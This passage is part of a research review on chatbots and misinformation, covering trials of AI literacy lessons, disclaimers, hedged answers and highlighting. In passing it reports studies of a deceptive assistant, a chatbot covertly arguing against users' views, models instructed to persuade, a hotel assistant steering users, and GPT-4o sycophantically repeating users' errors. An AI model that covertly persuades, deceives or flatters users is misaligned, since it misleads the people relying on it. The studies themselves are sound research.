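A person who changes their mind about one claim hasn't necessarily become better at judging the next. Jaidka and colleagues tested this with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore, using real photos with false captions. One photo showed a 2020 parade in support of President Trump in an Amish part of Ohio. It was shared as evidence that more than 200,000 Amish people had registered to vote for him in Pennsylvania in 2024.

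Participants got links, a written explanation, a chatbot that led them through the steps of checking a caption, or no help. The chatbot group's discernment improved the most at first, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation. A week later, without help, the group had lost its advantage, and its discernment had fallen relative to that of the group that never had any help. This happened mainly in India and Singapore.

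In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real. Their accuracy was 21% higher while an AI helped them, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start. Every participant used the AI, so the decline might have had another cause, such as people growing tired of the task.

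These results are consistent with the two-month effect on conspiracy beliefs, because people can remember why one theory is false without learning how to test another. But most of the other trials measured beliefs within minutes, so their results may overstate how much people retain.

Participants may also pay more attention than ordinary users. Costello, Pennycook and Rand excluded people who failed attention checks, and Luettgau and colleagues' participants spent nearly 20 minutes on two topics. Someone with a passing question may read only the first lines of a reply, and so could miss a correction as easily as a mistake.

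### Whether fears are overblown

Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown, because demand for misinformation, not supply, limits its spread. The web already holds more false stories than anyone could read, so people who want them can find them, and most others ignore them. On this view, cheaper production adds false stories that few people will read.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this moved their opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for one openly persuasive conversation. People who haven't asked for an argument seem hard to influence, though the participants were unusual. The researchers invited 4.97 million registered voters, and fewer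 than one in a thousand enrolled.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also asked participants to draft a social media post before and after talking to the AI. When the AI debunked a conspiracy theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. Promoting the theory raised that proportion by at most 9 points, and the rise was not clearly more than chance for any model. Participants didn't publish their posts, but the result suggests that people are reluctant to repeat a false claim in public when they only partly believe it.

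The British trial supports the broader point that chatbots needn't leave people worse informed than search engines do. So does the finding that chatbots failed less often than search engines on foreign propaganda.

The argument from demand is weaker for honest mistakes, however. Someone who asks about a tax allowance or a child's fever wants the truth and will believe a false answer, so their lack of interest in misinformation doesn't protect them. Participants in the study by He and colleagues had asked for a fact-check, and a wrong verdict often shifted their views as much as a right one.

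The strongest reply to Simon, Altay and Mercier is that one mistaken answer can reach many people, few of whom check it. In Yun and Bickmore's small survey, most people hadn't cross-checked health information from a chatbot. In the experiment with a deceptive assistant, people who skipped the video mostly accepted the assistant's false answers. The chatbots in a study by He and colleagues gave highly consistent verdicts on the same headline, so when a verdict was wrong, most people who asked about that headline would have got the same one.

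A trial that averages over many questions would find no difference between a chatbot and web search if both were wrong equally often, even though the chatbot sometimes misleads everyone at once. If 10,000 people look up the same thing on different web pages, and 10% of the pages are wrong, about 1,000 people read a false answer. If they all ask one chatbot that is wrong on 10% of questions, all 10,000 get a false answer to one question in ten and nobody does on the rest. The average is 1,000 per question either way. The real difference is smaller because web pages copy one another and chatbots vary their answers.

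Shared errors are harder to notice, because friends who ask the same chatbot will agree with one another. They are also easier to fix, because a company can correct its chatbot's answer for everyone who asks from then on, whereas nobody can correct a thousand separate web pages. People who have already read the wrong answer won't learn of the correction unless they ask again.

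## Trials of teaching people how chatbots fail

In a study by Jaidka and colleagues, participants judged photo captions better while a chatbot helped them, but lost the advantage within a week. Lessons are meant to have a longer effect by teaching people to judge answers on their own. Teachers had tried to teach people to judge false news for years before chatbots existed, and their results give some idea of what lessons about AI can achieve.

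### Tips for spotting false news

In April 2017 Facebook showed users in 14 countries a list of tips for spotting false news, such as being skeptical of headlines with shocking claims. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (Guess and colleagues, 2020) tested the tips by giving them to a random part of a representative American sample and then asking everyone to rate headlines on a four-point scale.

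The tips lowered belief in false headlines by 0.20 points and belief in mainstream headlines by 0.05. The share of people who rated a false headline as accurate fell from 32% to 24%. Discernment, the gap between people's ratings of mainstream and false headlines, rose by 0.15 points, from about 0.55 to 0.70. This is a 26.5% improvement, a large percentage because the gap was small to begin with.

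About three weeks later, a third of the gain remained. In a well-educated online sample in India, the tips improved discernment by 17.5%, but the gain was gone by the follow-up. In a largely rural part of northern India, where the researchers interviewed people face to face, the tips had no measurable effect.

A 2024 meta-analysis, *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation*, combined 49 experiments with 81,155 participants. On average, training lowered belief in misinformation by 0.27 standard deviations, so the typical trained person believed it less than about 61% of untrained people did. Training also improved discernment by 0.76 standard deviations and reduced sharing of misinformation by 1.04. Guess and colleagues found no clear change in people's willingness to share false headlines, so the effect on sharing seems to vary a lot between programs.

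Many programs also make people doubt true information. In *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism*, tips made American adults more skeptical of both accurate and inaccurate cancer news. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* tested Bad News, an online game about misinformation techniques. Afterward, players rated misinformation as less reliable (by 0.37 standard deviations), but they also rated real news as slightly less reliable (by 0.10). Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, tested the game again with Indian headlines and found no evidence that players became better at telling true headlines from false ones. Liao and Sundar's test used only false items, so it couldn't detect added doubt about true ones.

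People may also need less help spotting false news than the designers of these programs assume. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* combined results from 194,438 people in 40 countries, who rated true news as much more accurate than news that fact-checkers had debunked. They were slightly more likely to doubt true stories than to believe false ones. The researchers suggest that most people have the skills to spot false stories but sometimes lack the motivation. In *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, a financial incentive helped people judge scientific information, even when it was technical.

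The argument about motivation applies less well to chatbots. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues were barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones just by reading them. Trying harder would probably not have helped them much unless they could also look the answers up.

### Leaving the page

Professional fact-checkers spend little time on an unfamiliar website. They open new tabs to find out what others say about the people behind it, a habit researchers call lateral reading. For example, the International Life Sciences Institute describes itself on its website as a nonprofit that works to improve health, but a quick search elsewhere shows that large food companies fund it.

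*Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* contrasts lateral reading with older classroom checklists such as the CRAAP test, in which students examine a page's currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. A checklist keeps students reading the page, where a dishonest publisher controls what they see.

In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021) tested six lessons in a required government course in an American school district. About 500 high school students took part, and half followed the usual curriculum. Andrews (2022), in *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, reports that students who took the lessons doubled their scores on a test of spotting dubious websites, but still earned only half the possible points. Because the doubling compares the same students before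 and after the lessons, some of the improvement may have happened anyway.

Part of this method doesn't work on a chatbot's answer, which may have no author, publisher or web address to investigate. A student who looked up ChatGPT's reputation would learn how often it is right, but not whether a particular answer is. Tips about shocking headlines also help little, because a wrong answer can be about something as ordinary as a birthday. Wineburg and Ziv write in *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?* that young people judge online content by how it looks and sounds, and that this is a bigger problem with AI, which can make even invented content persuasive.

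The habit of checking other sources also applies to chatbot answers, but readers have to look up the claim instead of the publisher. Someone who reads in a chatbot's answer that Scotland offers a certain grant can search for the grant and open the government's page. If the answer has links, the reader can check that the linked page contains the claim and then investigate its publisher in the usual way. Fact-checkers' habit of scanning the search results before clicking also helps, because the AI summary at the top may contain the same mistake.

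Searching online to check misinformation could make people more likely to believe it, according to research by Aslett and colleagues cited in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026). The risk is probably highest when a claim is so new or obscure that reliable sources haven't covered it.

Teachers can already find lessons that adapt lateral reading to chatbots. In the Digital Inquiry Group's *AI Chatbot Claims*, students learn how chatbots produce information and then investigate a chatbot's claims. Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?* is a 60-minute lesson on AI search tools. Both are lesson plans, not trials, so they don't show how much students learn.

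### Explaining how a chatbot works

AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work, where they fail and how to use them well. The simplest way to teach it is with a short text. Puppart and Aru (2025) tested this approach in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*.

In October 2024, researchers randomly gave Estonian students in their last year of high school either a full lesson or only its general introduction, which described ChatGPT and its strengths. The full lesson also explained that ChatGPT predicts the next token, showed screenshots of real errors and gave advice on using it. Students spent about four minutes reading the lesson. The analysis covers 19 students who read the full lesson and 17 who read only the introduction.

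The students then saw eight math puzzles, each with a solution from GPT-4o, and decided whether to use it. Four of the solutions were right and four were wrong. Students who rejected a solution chose their own answer from four other options.

| | Introduction only | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions accepted | 56% | 49% |
| Right solutions rejected | 19% | 37% |

The lesson had no clear effect on overreliance, since a difference of 7 points could easily be due to chance in a group this small. But it raised underreliance by about 18 points, which is less likely to be due to chance. Students who read the full lesson made the right decision about ChatGPT's solution on an average of 4.6 of the eight puzzles, compared with 5.0 for the others.

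The trial had only 36 students, so the lesson's effect on acceptance of wrong solutions could plausibly be anything from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise. The trial is therefore weak evidence that such lessons can't reduce overreliance. Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson made students more averse to ChatGPT in general, because that should have lowered acceptance of wrong solutions too. But it did fall a little, and the sample is too small to rule out a general increase in doubt.

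The researchers also excluded five students who read the lesson in under 30 seconds. They didn't apply this rule to the much shorter introduction, so the lesson group may have had fewer careless students.

A tendency to reject right answers leads to more errors as chatbots improve. If 90 of 100 answers were right and students kept accepting and rejecting at the rates in the table, those who read only the introduction would misjudge about 23 answers. Those who read the full lesson would misjudge about 38, including 33 right answers they rejected. In practice, students would probably come to trust such an accurate chatbot more.

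Students who rejected a wrong solution also rarely chose the right one. In one puzzle about an old scale, ChatGPT's solution gave an object a weight of minus 200 grams, yet 19 of the 36 students accepted it. Of the 17 who rejected it, only two chose the right answer. Across all four wrong solutions, students who rejected ChatGPT's answer were right 32% of the time, compared with 25% expected from random guessing.

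Students who read the full lesson thought they had learned more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely. They didn't report learning more about its limitations, perhaps because they already knew about them. The lesson didn't noticeably change their confidence in their answers or how long they took to decide.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate lesson called LLMimic, a game of about 15 minutes in which people play a language model going through the stages of its training. Players first predict the next token, then imitate sample answers to questions, and finally choose the better of two acceptable replies. The game scores each choice immediately and explains the idea behind it, including what a hallucination is.

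The researchers recruited American adults online in December 2025 and analyzed results from 274 of them. About half played the game, and the rest watched a video on the history of AI. Afterward, players rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70, compared with 51.4 for the video group. Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale in both groups, so the game had no clear effect on trust.

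Each participant then talked to an AI that asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, asked for money for no particular cause, or recommended hotels and promoted some of them as "featured". Nobody paid real money. The odds that the AI persuaded a participant were 42% lower among those who had played the game. If the AI persuaded half of those who hadn't played, it would persuade about 37% of those who had. The true reduction in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 66%.

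The AI persuaded fewer players in all three situations, including the request to help a real charity. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game may make players more resistant to AI persuasion in general, whether or not the AI is manipulative. Players rated the hotel assistant as more truthful than the video group did, which Fan and colleagues see as a sign of discernment. But the assistant was steering people toward particular hotels, so a higher rating isn't clearly a better judgment.

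Fan and colleagues didn't test whether players could spot wrong answers. A person can believe everything a charity says and still refuse to give it money, so a refusal doesn't show that a player rejected a false statement.

### Practicing with a chatbot

Other trials taught people what to do during a conversation with a chatbot. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-hour workshop for students aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school. The researchers explained how language models work and why a fluent answer can be wrong. In small groups, students then predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, evaluated the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

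Two days later, the students solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. A control group that hadn't attended the workshop did the same. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, but the students didn't know that the researchers had deliberately left important details out of some prompts.

| | No workshop (40 students) | Workshop (76 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
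| Accepted a good prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

Students who had attended the workshop were less willing to use poor prompts and about twice as likely to ask for more when they did use one. Whether they judged the chatbot's answer correct also depended more on the quality of the prompt. They accepted good prompts slightly less often, but this difference could be due to chance.

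Some of this could still be general reluctance, since the workshop group accepted fewer prompts overall and the researchers couldn't show that it had become better at telling good prompts from poor ones. In the control group, students scored about 4 points lower out of 20 when they replaced a good prompt with their own. But the workshop group had no such loss, so it may have learned how to write a usable replacement.

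The school assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable, not at random, so the workshop classes may have been better at science to begin with. That could explain the one-point difference in the final score, but it less obviously explains the doubling in follow-up questions.

Students' questionnaire answers were a poor guide to what they did. The workshop barely changed their attitudes to AI, including their trust in it, and their opinions about AI were unrelated to their scores. With questionnaires alone, Clerc and colleagues would have concluded that the workshop did almost nothing.

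Training can also target a single failure, such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, trained 60 adults with an average age of 50 and little experience of chatbots. Participants did two tasks before the training and two after it. In each task, they made their own ranking for an imagined survival situation, discussed it with GPT-4o and submitted a final ranking.

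All 60 participants watched a video about AI literacy and sycophancy. A second video then taught 28 of them to write clear, well-structured prompts. The other 32 learned to leave their own assumptions out of the prompt, ask for criticism and request evidence.

GPT-4o gave worse advice to participants whose own rankings were worse. Their first rankings included an average of 2.2 items that weren't in the experts' ranking, and GPT-4o's advice repeated some of them. The more of these items it repeated, the less accurate the final ranking was.

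The special training didn't reduce how many of a participant's mistaken items reappeared in the advice or make final rankings more accurate. It did reduce exact copying, in which GPT-4o put a wrong item in the same position as the participant had. The odds of this fell to about a quarter of what they would have been with the general training. But GPT-4o's order of the wrong items was closer to participants' own in the specially trained group from the start, so some of the drop may be a return to normal.

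Everyone in the trial had some training, so it can't show how either version compares with no training. Final accuracy didn't clearly improve from the earlier tasks to the later ones in either group, which is a discouraging sign for both versions.

Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that some of the copying happens because words already in a conversation become more likely to appear in what the model writes next, rather than because of a tendency to please users. A user's wrong ranking can therefore shape the advice even if they ask for criticism. Users could avoid this by asking for the chatbot's ranking before revealing their own, though the trial didn't test that separately.

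### Why the results differ

The four trials measured different things, and only Puppart and Aru's directly tested whether people accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones.

| Trial | Knowledge | Stated trust | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Self-rated knowledge rose, except about limitations | Not reported | No clear change in acceptance | Acceptance fell |
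| Clerc and colleagues | Not tested directly | Little change | Acceptance not reported, but more follow-up questions after poor prompts | Acceptance not reported, but no clear fall for good prompts |
| Fan and colleagues | Self-rated knowledge rose | Fell equally in both groups | Not tested | Not tested |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Users' errors reappeared as often, and final accuracy didn't change | Not reported |

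The effect of a lesson probably depends on what it teaches. A list of chatbots' failings gives students a reason to trust every answer less, but no way to tell which answers are wrong. The workshop taught students to notice when a prompt left something out and to ask another question. Urging distrust alone seems to do little good. In an experiment by Peters and Scharlau, participants sorted images of geometric shapes with AI advice that got worse over time. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* reports that a call for skepticism didn't improve their performance and tended to lower it.

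The workshop also gave students practice by letting them see the answer each prompt produced, whereas Puppart and Aru's students only read about errors. Research on AI-generated images supports using examples. Kamali and colleagues cite an experiment by Bray and colleagues in which a written checklist of visual clues, with no examples or feedback, made people no better at spotting fakes. In Kamali and colleagues' own experiment, an expert spent 30 minutes showing 32 American intelligence analysts 57 real and AI-generated images and pointing out what to look for.

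The analysts' accuracy rose by 9 points from 72%. Most of the gain came from real images, where accuracy rose by about 14 points, so the training reduced needless doubt. Earlier training with pictures of faces had often increased it. But because every analyst had the training, some of the improvement may have come from having already judged 40 images. Readers of a chatbot's answer also have no equivalent of a malformed hand to look for.

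Practice seems to help only if people do some of the judging themselves. Rani and colleagues' participants practiced for a month with an AI that corrected them, and their unaided accuracy fell. It fell faster within sessions than between them, which suggests that tiredness or short-term dependence on the AI was partly responsible. People don't learn well from ordinary chatbot use either. *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025) describes an experiment with 153 Taiwanese high school students learning to program. Those who used ChatGPT for three weeks learned less than those who didn't, which the researchers attributed partly to ChatGPT's errors and students' overreliance on it.

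Longer lessons may work better, but the evidence is mixed. The meta-analysis of media literacy programs found stronger effects for programs with several sessions than for those with one. Democratic Erosion's *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation* (2024), a review of programs in the Global South, found that intensive programs weren't necessarily better than brief ones. The workshop was much longer than Puppart and Aru's text and also included practice, so comparing the two can't show which difference mattered.

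The tasks also differed in difficulty. A student who knows no science can notice that a prompt leaves out part of a question, but finding the error in a puzzle's solution requires doing the math. General knowledge about AI can't replace knowledge of the subject. People who don't know the subject have to check another source, and none of the four trials measured whether they did. Clerc and colleagues say their workshop didn't cover checking other sources.

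Puppart and Aru cite another experiment, by Morrill and Noetel, in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. The experiment used a simulated AI system, which people may not trust in the same way as ChatGPT, a system they already know. Chance may also explain some of the disagreement between these trials, and repeating them with larger samples would help test this.

### Whether people who know more are less overconfident

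Lessons in AI literacy are based on the assumption that people who understand AI will judge it better. Some studies support this. Puppart and Aru describe research by Horowitz and Kahn in which people who knew more about AI were less likely to rely on it too much or too little.

They also cite a study of doctors' treatment choices by Jacobs and colleagues. Clinicians who said they were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation as those who said they were "extremely familiar" with it. This doesn't show that the less familiar group followed the AI too often, because some of its recommendations may have been right.

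However, Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people who used ChatGPT overestimated how well they had done, and those with more AI literacy overestimated by more. Without AI, the least skilled people usually overestimate themselves most, a pattern called the Dunning-Kruger effect. Biswas and colleagues likewise found that people who knew more about AI started with higher estimates of a system's accuracy.

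These findings don't necessarily conflict, because people can be overconfident about different things. Someone who knows AI well may be good at recognizing tasks it handles badly, but too sure that they caught every mistake in the work they did with it. People who know a lot about AI may also have learned about it because they like it, so their confidence could come from enthusiasm rather than knowledge.

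The way researchers measure AI literacy adds to the confusion. Kamali and colleagues cite a review by Lintner, which found that most AI literacy tests ask people to rate themselves and that there is little evidence the tests are valid. People who are overconfident about AI will probably also rate their AI literacy highly, so overconfidence and self-rated literacy can rise together even if real knowledge has no effect. Fan and colleagues' results also cast doubt on self-ratings. Their game raised self-rated literacy and made people harder to persuade, but people with higher self-ratings weren't noticeably harder to persuade than others.

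A lesson can therefore make people feel better informed without improving their decisions, as seems to have happened to Puppart and Aru's students. A school that evaluated such a lesson by asking students whether it taught them about chatbots would record it as a success.

### School programs and legal duties

Large programs usually report how many people they reach, which is much easier to count than the errors those people later catch. Facebook's tips appeared in 14 countries. In India, WhatsApp and a software industry association announced plans to train nearly 100,000 people to spot misinformation. Guess and colleagues' trial suggests that the benefits may be uneven, since similar tips had no measurable effect in rural northern India.

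Evidence about national programs is scarce. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes a review of community health literacy programs in which only seven studies out of 1,117 articles met the reviewers' standards. School lessons had better support, but mainly for short-term gains in knowledge and skills.

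In early 2025, Estonia and South Korea were planning to bring AI systems into public education in the hope of improving learning, according to Puppart and Aru. Giving students access to a chatbot doesn't teach them how it fails, and the number of students with accounts doesn't measure how well they judge its answers.

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, plans to assess media and AI literacy in the 2029 round of PISA, its international tests of 15-year-olds. The results should allow comparisons between countries, which few studies of AI literacy offer. They won't show by themselves which lessons work, because a country may score well for other reasons, such as generally good schools. They will be more useful if students have to judge right answers as well as wrong ones.

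Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act makes AI literacy a legal matter for organizations that provide AI systems or use them in their work. The European Parliament (2026) adopted changes to the act on 16 June, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* gives 27 July as the date they took effect.

Under the amended article, these organizations must still take measures to support AI literacy among their employees and others who act on their behalf. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that they don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level. *Artículo 4 del Reglamento Europeo de Inteligencia Artificial* (Muñoz-Gallego, 2026) reports that, according to Brussels, no course or certificate guarantees compliance by itself.

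The change makes the duty easier to meet, since an employer can more easily show that it offered training than that every employee learned something. But people who complete training may still not change what they do. The lawyer in Brinsa's example, whose firm had trained its staff, still filed a brief with false quotations.

Article 4 also leaves out most of the people who ask chatbots questions. It covers a hospital employee who uses an AI system at work, but not a patient who asks ChatGPT about their symptoms at home.

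## Trials of warnings and interface changes

A change to a chatbot's wording or interface reaches everyone who uses it, not just the people who take lessons about chatbots. Companies can warn users, have the chatbot express uncertainty, mark the doubtful parts of an answer or make its sources easier to check.

### Who should carry the burden

An organization can try to reduce its chatbot's errors, for example by having it answer from checked documents, or it can try to change how users respond to those errors. In their research review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) found that organizations mostly rely on disclosure to change how users respond.

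One argument for putting the burden on companies rather than users is that users can't see a model's internal probabilities. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, these were a much better guide to whether an answer was correct than readers' own judgment, and only the company can display them. The company also controls the advertising, and Blanchard and colleagues point out that promoting a tool as reliable can cancel the effect of its disclaimer. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission began a crackdown on deceptive claims about AI. In one case, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 for marketing its chatbot as the equivalent of a human lawyer.

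In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

The counterargument is that no label can replace a user's judgment. A company can label only the errors its system detects, and a model can give wrong answers with high confidence. A label also cannot supply a symptom that a patient forgot to mention. Courts have punished lawyers for citing invented cases in filings, reasoning that the lawyers were responsible for checking them.

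These rulings consistently placed responsibility on whoever gave the information to someone else. They offer little guidance about a person who asks a general chatbot about their own fever. For that person, it matters in practice whether changing the product helps them accept right answers and reject wrong ones, and how much checking they still have to do.

### Standing disclaimers

The easiest change is to add a permanent notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomized trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which this warning didn't change how medical students used ChatGPT's advice on diagnoses. They also describe an experiment in which Spearing and colleagues gave people reasons to distrust AI as a source. General trust in AI fell, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced people's reasoning about as much as before. The warning icon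 in Liao and Sundar's experiment also had no effect by itself.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) got a better result with a disclaimer. They asked 400 Americans to solve two hard logic questions from the law school admission test and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o that might be good or bad, and answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the chatbot might not know their full situation.

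The researchers divided the share of good advice that people followed by the share of bad advice they followed. A score of 1 means that people can't tell the two apart. Ben, from the earlier example, would score 1.07. The ratio can rise even if people follow less advice of both kinds. For example, if people who followed 80% of good advice and 60% of bad advice now follow 60% and 40%, the ratio rises from 1.33 to 1.5, although the gap is still 20 percentage points.

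The disclaimer raised the ratio on the logic questions because people followed more of the good advice and less of the bad. It had no such effect on the jar task. The one good result could be due to chance, since each person answered only two logic questions and the researchers tested several features on two tasks.

None of the features clearly improved people's final answers. Across all groups, participants got 36% of the logic questions right on their own and 46% after seeing the chatbot's advice. They would have reached 62% if they had gone with the right answer whenever either they or the chatbot had it. In some conditions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one.

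People's own reports are poor evidence of how much a disclaimer influenced them. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to read short paragraphs of advice and rate the disclaimer's influence on them from 1 to 5. The average was 3.40 for paragraphs with a bold disclaimer and 3.12 for paragraphs with none. One participant said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits and so increased their confidence. This suggests a warning could backfire, but a single comment in a small survey doesn't show how often that happens.

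Medical disclaimers have nearly disappeared from chatbots' answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked models 500 medical questions three times each and counted explicit statements that the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice. These appeared in 26.3% of answers from 2022 and 0.97% from 2025. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the 2025 figure from four, two of which never gave a disclaimer.

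Sharma and colleagues didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, and they used the models through a developers' interface, so they would have missed any notice that an app displays around the answer. They report a similar fall in disclaimers for questions about medical images, to 1.05% in 2025. That figure doesn't fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 68.8% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the other images, which alone would put the average for the four models at around 10%.

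One proposal is to make disclaimers compulsory in every medical answer. The trials give little reason to expect this to help much, at least if the wording is general. Even when disclaimers were more common, they were often missing where a mistake could do the most harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions.

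### A warning about persuasion

A short warning can have a large effect when the danger is deliberate persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Each participant stated a view on a political issue, talked to a model that had been instructed to change that view, and then stated their view again. In the first experiment, the issue was housing policy. In the second, it was one of 15 issues, such as the death penalty.

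Before the conversation, some participants read a few sentences warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may emphasize one side of an issue, and can be prompted to persuade or manipulate. The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (plausible range 37 to 60%). In the second experiment, also telling people which side the model would take made no clear difference.

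The 48% is an average of percentage reductions. In absolute terms, the warning reduced the change by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and the average change without a warning was 8.4 points, which suggests a reduction of about a quarter. The two averages weight the experiments differently, so a quarter isn't a better estimate, but the size of the effect is less certain than the 48% figure alone suggests.

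General trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could easily be due to chance. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning was targeted. The warning may still have made people resist good arguments as much as bad ones. Every model in the experiments argued for one side, and the researchers measured how much people's views changed, not whether their beliefs became more accurate.

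The warning also included a statement that models "sometimes make honest mistakes", but the experiments didn't test whether it helped people notice any. There are two reasons to doubt that it would. People who suspect a motive can look for one-sided arguments and discount them, but a wrong birthday isn't part of an argument. People can also reject a political argument and keep their original view, but someone who asks for this year's tax allowance usually has no earlier answer to keep.

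Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs. A similar warning made no clear difference in the conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, though the experiments were too imprecise to rule out that it halved the AI's persuasive effect. Because the AI was arguing for the truth, halving its effect would have left people with less accurate beliefs than if they had seen no warning.

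### "I'm not sure, but..."

A chatbot can express doubt in some answers and not in others, unlike a standing notice, which is always there. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 Americans to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions using any sources they liked. Most also saw answers presented as coming from an "AI system". The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot and had chosen the questions so that half the answers were wrong. In one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, the hedges were impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

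The table shows the share of participants' own answers that were correct.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

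Overall, participants got 63.9% of the questions right with the AI that never hedged, 67.9% with the one that used impersonal hedges, and 72.8% with the one that used first-person hedges. The gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. People who had no AI did best, at 74.2%, but only because the AI was wrong so often. At the rates in the table, the AI that never hedged would have helped people overall if it had been right more than about 75% of the time.

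The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was right. The hedges helped by prompting people to check other sources. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged answers.

Random hedges would stop helping as chatbots improved, so a chatbot that is usually right has to hedge selectively. Within the first-person group, a hedge lowered accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. With half the answers wrong, hedging clearly improves accuracy overall. With 90 of 100 answers right, hedging all of them would lose about 2.7 correct answers and gain only 0.8. The two effects cancel out when the AI is right about 74% of the time. These are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis, and when Kim and colleagues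 compared whole groups, they found no loss on the questions the AI got right.

Steyvers and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that hedges would better help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones if they matched the model's internal confidence. Chatbots' hedges don't reliably match it now, although "I'm not sure" was among the most common hedges that *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) collected from chat models.

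Companies also have a reason to avoid hedging. On a five-point scale, participants' willingness to use the system was 3.25 without hedges and 2.91 with first-person ones. A company whose chatbot expresses uncertainty could therefore lose users to one whose chatbot doesn't, which strengthens the case for outside rules. Kim and colleagues, who did the research at Microsoft, advise regulators against blanket requirements until there is more evidence. Their results show that small differences in wording matter, and regulators who prescribed the wording could easily choose the wrong one.

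### Marking the doubtful part

Highlighting can mark a single doubtful number, while a hedge at the start of a long answer leaves the reader to work out which part is doubtful. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) first measured how much people relied on an AI search tool without highlighting, then tested the tool with it.

In the first experiment, 90 people chose between pairs of SUVs for an imaginary delivery business. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and the rest used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered directly and gave no links. The AI users took 1.6 minutes per choice, while the search engine users took 3.4. On four easy pairs, the two groups were about equally accurate, with AI users right 95% of the time and search engine users 92%.

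The fifth pair included a Toyota for which the model tended to report the cargo space with the seats up instead of down. With the search engine, 93% of choices were correct, compared with 47% with the AI tool. Nobody who received a wrong answer queried it further. The two groups nonetheless rated their results as equally reliable, and the AI users enjoyed the experience much more.

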